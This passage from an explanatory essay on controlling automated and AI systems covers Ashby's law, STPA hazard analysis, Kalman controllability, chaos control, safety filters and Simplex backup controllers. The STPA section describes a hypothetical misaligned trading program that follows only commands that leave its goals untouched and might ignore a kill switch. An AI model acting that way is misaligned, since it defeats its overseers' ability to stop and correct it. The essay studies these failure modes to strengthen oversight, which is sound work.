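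Finally, the goals of a system's parts must be compatible enough with the goal of the whole. Two Amazon booksellers used programs that adjusted their prices automatically. The programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million, which made it impossible to sell. Neither program had malfunctioned, and anyone who knew both pricing rules could have calculated the price in advance.

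Part of a system can have the wrong goal and still be under perfect control. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery driver who steals a loaded truck. The driver controls the truck as well as ever, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. By contrast, a driver who wants to learn the guitar after work has a goal that is, in their terms, merely irrelevant to the company's.

The four requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. The Challenger accident, for example, can be explained by the seal's lack of capacity to deal with cold or by a conflict between the goals of launching frequently and launching safely. The list is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for assigning each accident a single cause. It also covers failures that have nothing to do with the machine. A saver in a coma has lost control, even if the portfolio program would follow instructions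 from anyone authorized to give them.

A failure in one part of a system does not necessarily spread to the whole. According to Chin and colleagues, the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, so the voyage would have achieved its purpose even though the crew had lost control of the ship.

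### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The requirement for variety comes from a law that the cybernetician Ross Ashby published in 1956. Suppose a self-driving car is crossing a narrow bridge, where the wind may push it a metre to the left, a metre to the right, or not at all. The car can steer a metre to the left or right, or go straight on. Its final position depends on both the wind and the steering:

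| | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wind pushes left** | 2 m left | 1 m left | Centre |
| **No wind** | 1 m left | Centre | 1 m right |
| **Wind pushes right** | Centre | 1 m right | 2 m right |

A car that can make all three responses can always stay in the centre. If the steering jams so that the car cannot turn left, a wind from the left will push it at least a metre off course. A perfect forecast of every gust would not help, because the car still could not turn left.

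In general, suppose there are *d* possible disturbances and *r* possible responses, and that any one response gives a different result for each disturbance. Each response can then produce the desired result for at most one disturbance, so the controller needs at least *d* responses to always get that result. If it has fewer, it must use some response for at least *d*/*r* disturbances, and each of those disturbances will lead to a different result. The number of different results therefore cannot be less than *d*/*r*. For three winds and two responses, *d*/*r* is 1.5, so there must be at least two results.

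The condition about different results matters because one response can sometimes replace three. If the car pulls over before the bridge, it stays safe in all three winds, which is enough if the passenger cares only about safety and not about crossing.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, and argue that control depends on what it will actually do. A powerful heater cannot keep a house warm in a blizzard if the owner has capped its output to save fuel. Similarly, rules that keep a system in line with its owner's goals often limit what it can do. A car that must never cross a solid white line is less likely to meet oncoming traffic, but it may sit behind a fallen tree until someone moves the tree.

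Even a system with a suitable response may not be able to repeat it often enough. A missile defence that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand launched together.

### Tracing a loss of control to a command

An investigator can use these requirements to decide where to look for a failure, but not to identify which command somebody should have given, or when. Engineers in safety-critical industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this. STPA is based on STAMP, a theory of accidents that treats organizations and their machines as systems of controllers and controlled processes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI.

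Under STAMP, people lose control when a system goes outside limits called safety constraints. This definition differs from Scherer's. If a rule limited metals to a tenth of the saver's account, a larger purchase of copper would count as a loss of control under STAMP, even if the saver could undo it in minutes.

An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are the states of the system that could lead to them.
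2. Map who or what gives commands, what receives them, and how information gets back.
3. For each command, ask how giving it or failing to give it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues illustrate these with an imaginary intelligence agency that tries to prevent bombings in crowded places by using an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The agency's staff might fail to withdraw an agent that misses threats, or withdraw it too late. They might introduce errors by updating an agent that works well, or put a faulty one back into service because they wrongly believe it is safe.

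The paper lists possible causes in a table, with one scenario per row. The row below concerns the use of a kill switch, with an added example from portfolio management.

| Entry in the row | Example |
|---|---|
| **Phase:** operation | The program is trading a saver's account |
| **Hazard:** the system breaks a safety constraint | The account owes more than its limit |
| **Control action:** continued operation or the kill switch | A manager can leave the program running or shut it down |
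| **Unsafe control action:** nobody uses the switch, or the system runs for too long | The manager leaves the program running for another week |
| **Causal factor:** the controller has a wrong model of the system | The manager thinks the program aims for steady growth |
| **AI characteristics:** outer misalignment, agency and situational awareness | The program's training rewarded high monthly returns, and the program can act on that goal and recognize its own circumstances |

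"Outer misalignment" means that the goal developers specified in training differs from the one they wanted. The table shows the order of events from bottom to top. Training gave the program a goal that the manager did not know about, so the manager misjudged the program and left it running until the debt exceeded the limit.

The scenario in this row also includes an AI that obeys only commands that do not interfere with its own goals. The program may have followed every instruction for a year because none of them reduced its monthly returns, which would have strengthened the manager's mistaken belief. But a program that ignores the switch is a different problem from a manager who never uses it. Barrett and colleagues separate unsafe commands from commands that the system does not carry out, yet this row lists only unsafe commands. A better understanding of the program might prompt the manager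 to use the switch in time, but if the program would ignore the switch, the firm needs a way to stop trading that does not depend on the program, such as a broker who will refuse its orders.

A refusal can also be the safer choice. Barrett and colleagues include the case of an AI that disobeys because obeying would break a safety constraint, like a car that pulls over instead of stopping abruptly on a highway.

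In other scenarios, people understand the danger but still do nothing. An organization may depend so heavily on revenue from an AI system that it won't switch the system off. Safety rules may also lapse after a few years without accidents, when people take luck as proof that the rules were unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observes that control often deteriorates gradually until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Repairing only what that event broke leaves the causes of the deterioration in place. In the case of the flooded underpass, the company would need to reconnect the wire and also ask why nobody had tested the stop button.

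Barrett and colleagues limit their table to human controllers supervising a system in operation. They leave out groups of interacting AI agents and systems that modify themselves. They also note that no method of hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. The analysis gives no probabilities, so a firm must still decide which of the ways to lose control to deal with first.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

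If a machine acts fast enough, even the right command can come too late to control it. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but that their understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task. Because acting too slowly can nullify people's control, he rejected the common belief that they can always interfere with a machine because they made it.

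Wiener compared this to a driver who hits a wall before being able to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. If the wall comes into view 40 metres ahead, the driver will hit it at full speed even if the brakes work perfectly.

Missing information, as well as slow reactions, can cause people to lose control of a system. Wiener describes human action as "a feedback action", meaning that people need information about what is happening to know what to do next. A person with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because they cannot sense their body's position. Similarly, the owner of an automated factory that makes as many bottles as it can may go bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the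 factory at any time during those months, but needed faster sales figures to know that it was necessary.

Barrett and colleagues describe the same difficulty in modern terms. When an AI system acts too fast for people to respond to events, people have to act on predictions, and predictions about a fast, complex system may be poor.

Wiener also concluded that checkers programs that learned from experience had escaped their makers' fully effective control, since they could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. This example is less convincing because a programmer who loses at checkers can still switch off the computer.

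Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. He reported that it needed only 8 or 10 hours of play to become better than he was. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not specify how much weight to give each feature.

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* four months later. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He says that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine outputs only what people put into it, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or are derived from them by rules the programmer wrote.

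Even if this is right, it does not answer Wiener's point about time. The bottle factory has no will and follows its owner's instructions exactly, but it still bankrupts the owner. Similarly, a machine may keep pursuing the objective its programmers wrote down when the results are not what they wanted. This is the problem with a similar reassurance Scherer considers, that programmers seem to stay in charge because a machine can change its objectives only in ways its original programming allows.

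Two decades later, Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. In draft comments, he called an earlier paper by Wiener level-headed but described Wiener's later fears of automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and "largely unjustified", since computers had contributed so much to progress. That record is weak evidence against the warning, because there had been few chances to find out whether people could stop a fast machine that ran unattended. Samuel himself notes that people had mainly used computers to store and process information, and that the automatic factory did not yet fully exist.

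### Perfect prediction without control

In the driver's case, knowing about the wall earlier would have restored control. But someone who could predict a machine perfectly would not always be able to control it, as even a system with two variables shows.

Let *x* and *y* describe the system, and let *u* be the input that the controller chooses at each step. The system changes as follows:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.1 *x*(*t*)

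*y*(*t* + 1) = 0.9 *y*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

The controller can give *y* any value in a single step. For example, setting *u* to 50 − 0.9*y* makes *y* 50 at the next step. But neither *u* nor *y* appears in the equation for *x*, so the controller can't affect *x*. Whatever the controller does, *x* is 1.1ᵗ times its starting value after *t* steps, which is about 6.73 times after 20 steps. Anyone who knows the starting value can calculate every later value of *x* exactly, even though the controller can't change any of them.

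In larger systems, it may be hard to see from the equations which variables an input can reach. The engineer Rudolf Kalman developed a general test around 1960. For this example, the two equations can be combined into one:

*z*(*t* + 1) = *A* *z*(*t*) + *B* *u*(*t*)

Here *z* is the pair (*x*, *y*), *A* is the diagonal matrix diag(1.1, 0.9), and *B* is the column (0, 1). Applying the equation twice gives the state after two steps:

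*z*(2) = *A*² *z*(0) + *AB* *u*(0) + *B* *u*(1)

The inputs can therefore move the state only along *B* and *AB*. If these columns point in different directions, the controller can reach any state by choosing the right two inputs. If they lie on the same line, it can move the state only along that line. More steps do not help, because in a two-variable system *A*²*B* and all later terms are combinations of *B* and *AB*.

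Multiplying *A* by *B* gives *AB* = (0, 0.9). Putting the columns side by side gives the test matrix:

| | *B* | *AB* |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on *x*** | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect on *y*** | 1 | 0.9 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. Full control of two variables requires a rank of 2. The rank here is 1 because both columns point along *y*. The row of zeros means that no sequence of inputs can affect *x*.

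A debt can behave like *x*. Someone who borrows £1,000 at 10 per cent compound interest, under a contract that forbids any repayment for 20 years, will owe about £6,727 when the 20 years end. The borrower can calculate this sum on the day of signing but cannot change it.

A physical example is a car whose brakes have failed on a known slope. On a straight hill that drops one metre in twenty, ignoring friction and air resistance, the car gains about half a metre per second every second. If it starts from rest, after 20 seconds it is moving at nearly 10 metres per second and has rolled almost 100 metres. A passenger can calculate this but cannot slow the car. They can still set the cabin temperature, which corresponds to controlling *y*. Similarly, engineers on the ground can calculate the path of a satellite that has run out of fuel but cannot alter it.

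A lack of control can even make forecasting easier, because predicting *y* requires knowing what the controller will decide, while predicting *x* does not.

Failing Kalman's test is not always a problem. If *x* were multiplied by 0.9 instead of 1.1 at each step, the rank would still be 1, but *x* would shrink towards zero by itself. A controller who wanted it near zero would not need to intervene.

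Passing the test does not guarantee control in practice either, because the test assumes that inputs can be of any size. Suppose *B* is (1, 1), so that *u* affects both variables. *AB* is then (1.1, 0.9), the rank is 2, and the system passes. But if *u* must stay between −1 and 1, the controller cannot bring *x* down once it exceeds 10. From 8, the strongest input reduces *x* to 1.1 × 8 − 1 = 7.8. From 12, the same input is too weak, like the heater in the blizzard, so *x* rises to 12.2 and keeps growing.

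The result also depends on whose inputs *B* contains. The company operating the runaway car may be unable to change its speed, while the police can put a barrier across the road. The barrier is another input that affects the speed, so the company's loss of control is local in Scherer's sense.

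## How an unpredictable system can still be controlled

Systems that are unpredictable but under control are at least as common as those that are predictable but out of control, like the runaway car on a known slope. Someone walking a dog, for example, may not know which way it will pull next but can still keep it out of the road. Engineers control unpredictable machines in two main ways. They use feedback, which means repeatedly correcting a system based on what it has just done, and operating limits, which restrict its actions or the conditions in which it is used, whatever it decides within those limits.

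### Steering without a forecast

Suppose a car is driving along a road that is highest in the middle. If the car drifts off the centre line, the slope makes the drift grow by a fifth at every step. Gusts of wind also push the car, and nobody can foresee them. Let *x*(*t*) be the car's distance to the right of the centre line in centimetres, *u*(*t*) the steering correction and *w*(*t*) the gust:

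*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2 *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*)

The gusts are independent of each other and average zero. Their variance is 1, so a typical gust moves the car about a centimetre.

If nobody steers, *u* is zero. Each step multiplies the variance of the car's position by 1.2², or 1.44, and the new gust adds 1. For a car that starts on the centre line, the variance is 1 after one step, 2.44 after two, and (1.44ᵗ − 1)/0.44 after *t* steps. After 20 steps it is about 3,338, so the standard deviation is about 58 centimetres. Much of this spread comes from the earliest gusts, since the slope has by then magnified the first one 32 times.

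Now suppose a controller measures the car's position after each gust and sets *u*(*t*) to −1.2 *x*(*t*). The first two terms cancel, which leaves *x*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*). The standard deviation stays at 1 however long the car drives. The table covers four gusts, with figures in centimetres.

| Step | Gust | Position without steering | Correction | Position with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
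| 2 | −0.5 | 0.70 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.84 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.91 | −2.4 | 0.5 |

Each of these gusts pushed the car, and the controller removed the effect before the slope could magnify it. It did this without predicting any of the gusts.

The controller does need to know which way the steering moves the car and roughly how fast a drift grows, but the second figure can be quite wrong. If the correction is −*k* *x*(*t*), the standard deviation settles at 1/√(1 − (1.2 − *k*)²) for any *k* between 0.2 and 2.2. A controller that ignored the slope and used *k* = 1 would do almost as well as the ideal one, with a standard deviation of 1.02. But at *k* = 2.5 each correction overshoots, and the car zigzags off the road. (The example also assumes that the controller can measure and steer without delay, which would make prediction matter more.)

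Feedback also makes the car's position easier to predict and its steering harder to predict. At the start of the drive, an observer can now predict that the car will be within a few centimetres of the centre line at step 20, but not which way the steering wheel will be turning, because the corrections depend on the gusts.

### The control of chaos

A system can be unpredictable even if nothing happens to it by chance. A chaotic system follows a fixed rule, but the rule magnifies tiny differences in the starting state until a forecast is useless. A standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of an animal population:

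*x*(*t* + 1) = *r* *x*(*t*) (1 − *x*(*t*))

Here *x* is the population as a share of the largest possible one, and *r* sets how fast it grows. At *r* = 3.9 the population jumps between roughly 0.1 and 0.97 and never settles. An error in measuring it grows by about 60 per cent a step on average, so a forecast that starts out wrong by one part in a million is no better than a guess after about thirty steps.

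If the population were exactly 1 − 1/*r*, or about 0.744, it would stay there forever. This fixed point is unstable because each step moves a nearby population to the other side of it and makes the deviation about 1.9 times as large. A population that starts 0.01 above the fixed point moves to 0.019 below it, then 0.035 above it, and is soon far away.

Small adjustments to *r*, perhaps made by changing the food supply, can hold the population near the fixed point. There, a small increase in *r* raises the next value by *x*(1 − *x*), or about 0.191, times that increase. Cancelling a deviation *δ* therefore requires 0.191 × (change in *r*) = 1.9 *δ*, so *r* must change by about 9.97 *δ*. For a deviation of 0.01, *r* goes up to just under 4. The population then lands about 0.0009 below the fixed point, and a second correction brings it within 0.00001.

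If *r* can change by no more than 0.1, this works only within about 0.01 of the fixed point. The controller has to wait until the population comes that close on its own. The wait would average about 44 steps if the population visited all the values in its range equally often. It visits some more often than others, so this is only a rough estimate.

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) introduced the general method. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable orbits, paths that would repeat if nothing disturbed them. The controller finds some of these in a record of past measurements, selects the one that gives the best performance, waits for the system to come near it, and makes small corrections to keep the system there. The method needs no equations for the system, because the record also shows how the system behaves near the chosen orbit.

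Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can help a controller. A chaotic system contains many different orbits to choose from, and the sensitivity that prevents accurate long forecasts also lets a tiny adjustment have a large effect. In a system with one stable cycle, a small adjustment only shifts that cycle slightly.

In computer tests of the method on the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables, the average wait before control began was longer when the allowed adjustments were smaller. Random noise did no lasting harm if it was small and bounded. When the noise was occasionally large, the system stayed near the chosen orbit most of the time, but sometimes a shock pushed it away and it wandered until it came back.

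Within months, experimenters had used the method on a thin metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a changing magnetic field. They held the ribbon to a motion that repeated every cycle, then to one that repeated every second cycle, and switched between the two at will. *Controlling Chaos*, a later review in *Physics Today*, describes several such experiments. The method leaves the system uncontrolled before each capture and after each large shock. This is harmless for a ribbon, but it would make the method poorly suited to a car.

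### Safe sets and worst-case bounds

On the sloping road, feedback keeps the car near the centre line most of the time, but it cannot guarantee that the car always stays within a given limit if gusts can be any size. To guarantee that, engineers have to assume a maximum gust size.

Suppose no gust moves the car more than 2 centimetres, and the steering can move it up to 3 centimetres per step. The road crosses a narrow bridge, where the car will scrape a barrier if it gets 8 centimetres off centre. A program whose choices nobody can predict now controls the steering.

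The program should stop choosing the steering before the car is about to touch the barrier, because at 6 centimetres off centre even full steering towards the middle may be too weak. If the worst gust keeps coming, the car moves to 1.2 × 6 − 3 + 2 = 6.2 centimetres, then 6.44, and scrapes the barrier on the seventh step. At 5 centimetres, full steering can hold the car in place forever against the same gust, since 1.2 × 5 − 3 + 2 = 5.

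The positions up to 5 centimetres form a safe set, which *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines as a region from which the system can avoid failure at all future times. Positions between 5 and 8 centimetres are unsafe, though they are not yet failures. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives another example of such a state, a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour but has not hit anything yet. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea to conversation. An AI that gives advice about heating food should specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user puts the wrong one in the microwave.

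A safety filter checks each action a system is about to take and changes any that could lead to failure. On the bridge, the filter can allow any steering that would leave the car within 3 centimetres of the centre in still air, because the next gust can push the car at most 2 centimetres further. When the car is at the centre, the filter allows any steering. At 4 centimetres, the program must steer back by at least 1.8. At 5, it must steer fully towards the centre. The car will not reach the barrier, even though nobody can predict which of the permitted actions the program will choose.

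*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a common way to build such filters, using a function *h* that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. On the bridge, *h* could be 5 minus the car's distance from the centre. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero, so the car slows its drift before it reaches the edge.

It is easy to find a safe set that is too small to be useful. As Hsu and colleagues point out, a robot that never moves will never bump into anything, but it may not satisfy customers. Some early self-driving prototypes had a milder form of this problem and took the off-ramp when they could not find a safe gap to merge onto a moderately busy highway. The best filter therefore uses the largest safe set and changes an action only if that action might take the system outside the set.

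The bridge guarantee covers every gust up to 2 centimetres. Another kind of guarantee ensures only that failure is unlikely for a given distribution of gusts. Hsu and colleagues consider this appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but warn against relying on it for cars, where rare events may be the fatal ones. Fleet size also matters. If each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, a company running a million trips a day should expect about one crash a day.

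Testing alone is a poor substitute for these bounds. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, cite estimates that showing an automated car is acceptably safe might take hundreds of millions of miles of testing. To show where a filter helps, they calculate the rate of severe harm by multiplying four numbers: how often the system behaves hazardously, how often that leads to a critical event, how often nothing can control the event, and how often an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

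For example, suppose a car behaves hazardously once in 1,000 hours, a tenth of those cases become critical, half of the critical cases are uncontrollable, and a fifth of the uncontrollable cases cause severe harm. That gives one severe harm per 100,000 hours. If a filter reduces the uncontrollable share from a half to a hundredth, the rate falls to one per 5 million hours, even though the hazardous behaviour is as frequent and as hard to predict as before.

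### Backup controllers

The safe set on the bridge takes a line of arithmetic to find. For machines with many variables, computing the largest safe set may be infeasible. The Simplex architecture gets round this by pairing a complex controller that nobody has verified with a simple backup that engineers can verify, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that works as follows:

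1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates the state that the action would lead to.
3. From that state, the monitor simulates the backup, such as full braking, and checks that the system would stay within its limits until it reached a state known to be safe, such as standing still.
4. If the simulation succeeds, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

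The backup will work when it takes over because the monitor checked it one step earlier. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup might fly it in a circle through clear airspace.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the arrangement is meant to limit a learning controller's authority without requiring engineers to verify the controller itself. Engineers also don't need to repeat the verification whenever that controller changes, which matters most for programs that keep learning after release.

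A system of this kind saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without predicting or detecting the blackout, because it only needed to calculate that the jet was about to hit the ground and that the manoeuvre would still work.

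An abrupt switch to the backup can be rough on passengers and equipment, so some filters blend the two controllers gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested such a filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). The pilot had full control far from the limits, but as the jet approached a limit, the filter gave more weight to its own backup, a level turn away from the boundary. In 14 test scenarios, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, the jet stayed above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and inside its permitted airspace. The filter had no information about the pilot's intentions, so it should in principle impose the same limits on a program at the controls, although these tests used only a human pilot.

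The backup may not need to be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup's plans while the system is running. If the latest plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s provably avoided collisions even though their neural network controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

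### When the assumptions are false

Both methods need sensors that measure the system's state accurately enough. On the sloping road, a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre raises the standard deviation of the car's position from 1 to about 1.56 centimetres. A sensor stuck at zero is far worse, because the controller never steers and the car drifts as if it had no controller. A filter with bad information can even cause the accident it should prevent. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation sensor could make the collision avoidance system roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks for such failures and does not start a recovery if it detects one, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

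The controller must also be strong enough, like the heater in the blizzard. If steering can move the car at most 3 centimetres per step, it cannot bring the car back from more than 15 centimetres away without a helpful gust. When gusts have no maximum size, an unlucky series of them will eventually push the car that far, although it may take a very long time.

The guarantee on the bridge fails if a gust exceeds the assumed maximum. When the car is 5 centimetres off centre, a gust of 5 centimetres takes it to 1.2 × 5 − 3 + 5 = 8 centimetres off centre, and it scrapes the barrier despite full steering toward the centre.

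An incorrect model can put the edge of the safe set in the wrong place. If the slope makes a drift grow by half at each step, the car is safe only up to 2 centimetres off centre, and a filter that allows 5 centimetres will act too late. Singletary and colleagues saw a mild case of this in their flight tests. They capped the force that the pilot could command at four times gravity, but their simplified model of the controls did not capture how the jet would respond, and the measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a *g*. They suggest using a more detailed model or a larger safety margin.

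These conditions are hard to guarantee on a public road, where engineers cannot list everything that might happen. Safety standards therefore require developers to state the limits within which a car is meant to operate, such as certain roads and weather, and to give it a way to reach a low-risk state when it approaches those limits. This fallback helps only if the car can detect that it is approaching them.

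Engineers also have to check the monitor and its backup, which is easier if both are simple. They can check a rule such as "roll level and pull up" far more thoroughly than a neural network. Adding a second copy of the complex controller helps little, because both copies may misread the same road sign. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore recommends different algorithms or sensors that are less likely to fail together.

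### What remains uncontrolled

Controlling a chosen variable does not mean controlling everything the system does. The filter on the bridge keeps the car off the barriers, but the car may still be heading to the wrong town. Similarly, a safety guarantee covers only the kinds of failure its designers specified.

In the F-16 tests, the filter controlled the jet's position and limited the force on the pilot, but it did not control airspeed. The jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and Singletary and colleagues propose further limits on its angle to help prevent this. Flying too slowly is dangerous, so knowing that the jet stayed within its altitude limits is not enough to know that it was safe.

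Enforcing one limit can also break another. A jet might have to enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground, and a sudden climb that would normally save it could be disastrous while it is connected to a refuelling aircraft. The designers of the collision avoidance system therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not start a recovery during refuelling or landing, and the pilot can switch it off.

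For the same reason, a cap on borrowing would control how much the saver's portfolio program owes but not what it buys. The program could stay under the cap and still lose most of the saver's money on copper.

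## When control does depend on prediction

The controller on the sloping road did not need to forecast the wind because it detected the effect of each gust at once and the effect of steering was known. A person who checks on a machine once a day finds out late what has happened and may not know how the machine will respond to a correction. Several writers on AI argue that such a person can control the machine only if they can predict what it will do.

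### The prerequisite thesis

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) write in *Human control redressed* that "predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control of artificial intelligence." They reason that people who cannot predict a malfunction cannot intervene in time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quotes the sentence and adds that a driver who is meant to take over in difficult conditions may make things worse if they cannot foresee those conditions early enough.

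In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) says that without live supervision, an operator needs to predict accurately how the system will behave where it is used, including when it will fail, and be able to correct it when it goes wrong. A saver using the portfolio program would therefore need to know which markets it can't handle and how to sell.

Scharre counts any behaviour contrary to the operator's intentions as a loss of effective control, which makes the thesis partly true by definition. The copper trade would be a loss of control in this sense if the saver had not wanted it. If control instead means the ability to bring a system into a desired state, the thesis needs evidence.

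According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, passengers in a self-driving car only need to predict whether they will arrive safely. Nobody can predict each action the car takes on the way. This outcome prediction gives people control over whether to use the car, but it does not help them once the car has set off unless they can still stop or redirect it.

### Autonomous weapons

The dispute has practical consequences for weapons that select and attack targets without further human instruction. In April 2016 the ethicist Wendell Wallach spoke about these weapons to member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines.

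Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, argues that predictability is a matter of degree, since nothing except the laws of physics is absolutely predictable. Autonomous systems are complex and adaptive, so they will occasionally do something unexpected. Testing cannot rule this out, because each repaired error or new feature may change how the system behaves and require more testing. Wallach considers adequate retesting impossible for a weapon that keeps learning.

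Wallach then multiplies the probability of a bad event by its consequences. The same small chance of a mistake matters far more in a weapon that can launch a ballistic missile than in one that carries a machine gun. Wallach concludes that states should prohibit autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons and ban autonomous weapons broadly, perhaps with a few exceptions.

This argument links unpredictability to risk but leaves largely open whether anyone could intervene. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) addressed that question in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which warns that increasingly autonomous weapons may behave in unpredictable ways that are difficult to prevent. They are likely to be "tightly coupled", meaning that there is no slack between their parts, so a fault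 in one immediately affects the next. Operators may be unable to see some of these interactions, or may see them too late to respond.

UNIDIR's argument therefore depends on speed and hidden information as well as unpredictability. A weapon that chose its route unpredictably but waited an hour before firing would give its operators time to call it back.

### Predicting the response to an intervention

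Aviation offers a way to separate the prediction that control needs from the prediction it can do without. One definition used in accident research treats an aircraft as out of control when, among other things, the pilot's inputs no longer change its motion predictably. (Another definition looks at the result, and counts accidents in which the crew could not maintain control and the aircraft left its intended path beyond recovery.)

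Under the definition based on response, a pilot in turbulence can be in control without knowing where the next jolt will come from, as long as the aircraft responds normally. Pulling the nose up normally makes an aircraft climb, but in a stall, when air no longer flows smoothly over the wings, it can make the aircraft sink faster. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Loss of Control–In Flight (LOC-I)*, loss of control usually occurs because the aircraft enters conditions outside its normal envelope. This often happens quickly and takes the crew by surprise.

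The sloping road can show how much uncertainty about the response a controller can tolerate. Suppose the steering itself is now unreliable, so that a correction *u*(*t*) moves the car by *b*(*t*) *u*(*t*), where *b*(*t*) varies at random from step to step:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2 (*x*(*t*) + *b*(*t*) *u*(*t*)) + *w*(*t*)

The controller sees the position perfectly and knows that *b* has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, but learns its actual value only after steering. If the correction is −*k* *x*(*t*), the average squared deviation is multiplied at each step by 1.44 times the average of (1 − *k* *b*)², and the new gust then adds 1. The best choice of *k* is *μ*/(*μ*² + *σ*²), which makes the multiplier

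1.44 *σ*²/(*μ*² + *σ*²)

If this is below 1, the variance stays bounded. Otherwise it grows without limit, whatever the controller does. For this road, the steering's standard deviation must be less than about 1.5 times its mean.

Suppose the steering sometimes works backwards, so that *b* is either 1 or −1. The controller can keep the variance bounded only if this happens on fewer than about 22 per cent of steps. If it happens half the time, the best policy is not to steer at all, and the car drifts away. If the steering is reliable, doubling the size of the gusts only doubles the spread of the car's position.

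This is a special case of a result by Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*. They measure, in bits per step, how quickly a controller with unreliable steering can reduce a deviation. For a measure of stability based on the average of |*x*|^*η*, where *η* = 2 corresponds to the variance, this capacity is

*C* = max −(1/*η*) log₂ E[|1 + *b* *d*|^*η*]

Here "max" means choosing the best steering ratio *d* = *u*/*x*. A system that multiplies deviations by *a* at each step can be stable in this sense if *C* is greater than log₂ *a*, but not if *C* is smaller. A related capacity applies to the weakest sense of stability. Ranade and Sahai prove that, for a broad class of random steering, if this capacity is too small, the probability that the car is beyond any given distance approaches 1 whatever strategy the controller uses.

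The prerequisite thesis is therefore right about one kind of prediction. A controller must be able to predict, at least roughly, the effects of its own interventions. The saver can do this when the instruction to sell always works.

### How delay makes prediction necessary

Suppose the steering is reliable again but the controller receives the car's position *d* steps late. It stores the corrections it has made since then, so it can calculate where the car would be now if there had been no further gusts. Its best strategy is to steer to correct for that estimated position.

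The gusts it has not yet seen remain. The newest has its original size, the one before it has grown by a factor of 1.2, and the oldest has grown by 1.2*ᵈ*. The car's next position is therefore

*x*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) + 1.2 *w*(*t* − 1) + … + 1.2*ᵈ* *w*(*t* − *d*)

Because the gusts are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the position is

1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + … + 1.44*ᵈ*

No controller can improve on this, because it has no information about the unseen gusts. The last column of the table gives the share of steps on which the car would be more than 8 centimetres off centre if the gusts followed a normal distribution. The barriers on the narrow bridge stood 8 centimetres from the car's centred position.

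| Delay in steps | Standard deviation (cm) | Steps more than 8 cm off centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Practically none |
| 2 | 2.1 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 5 | 4.2 | About 6 per cent |
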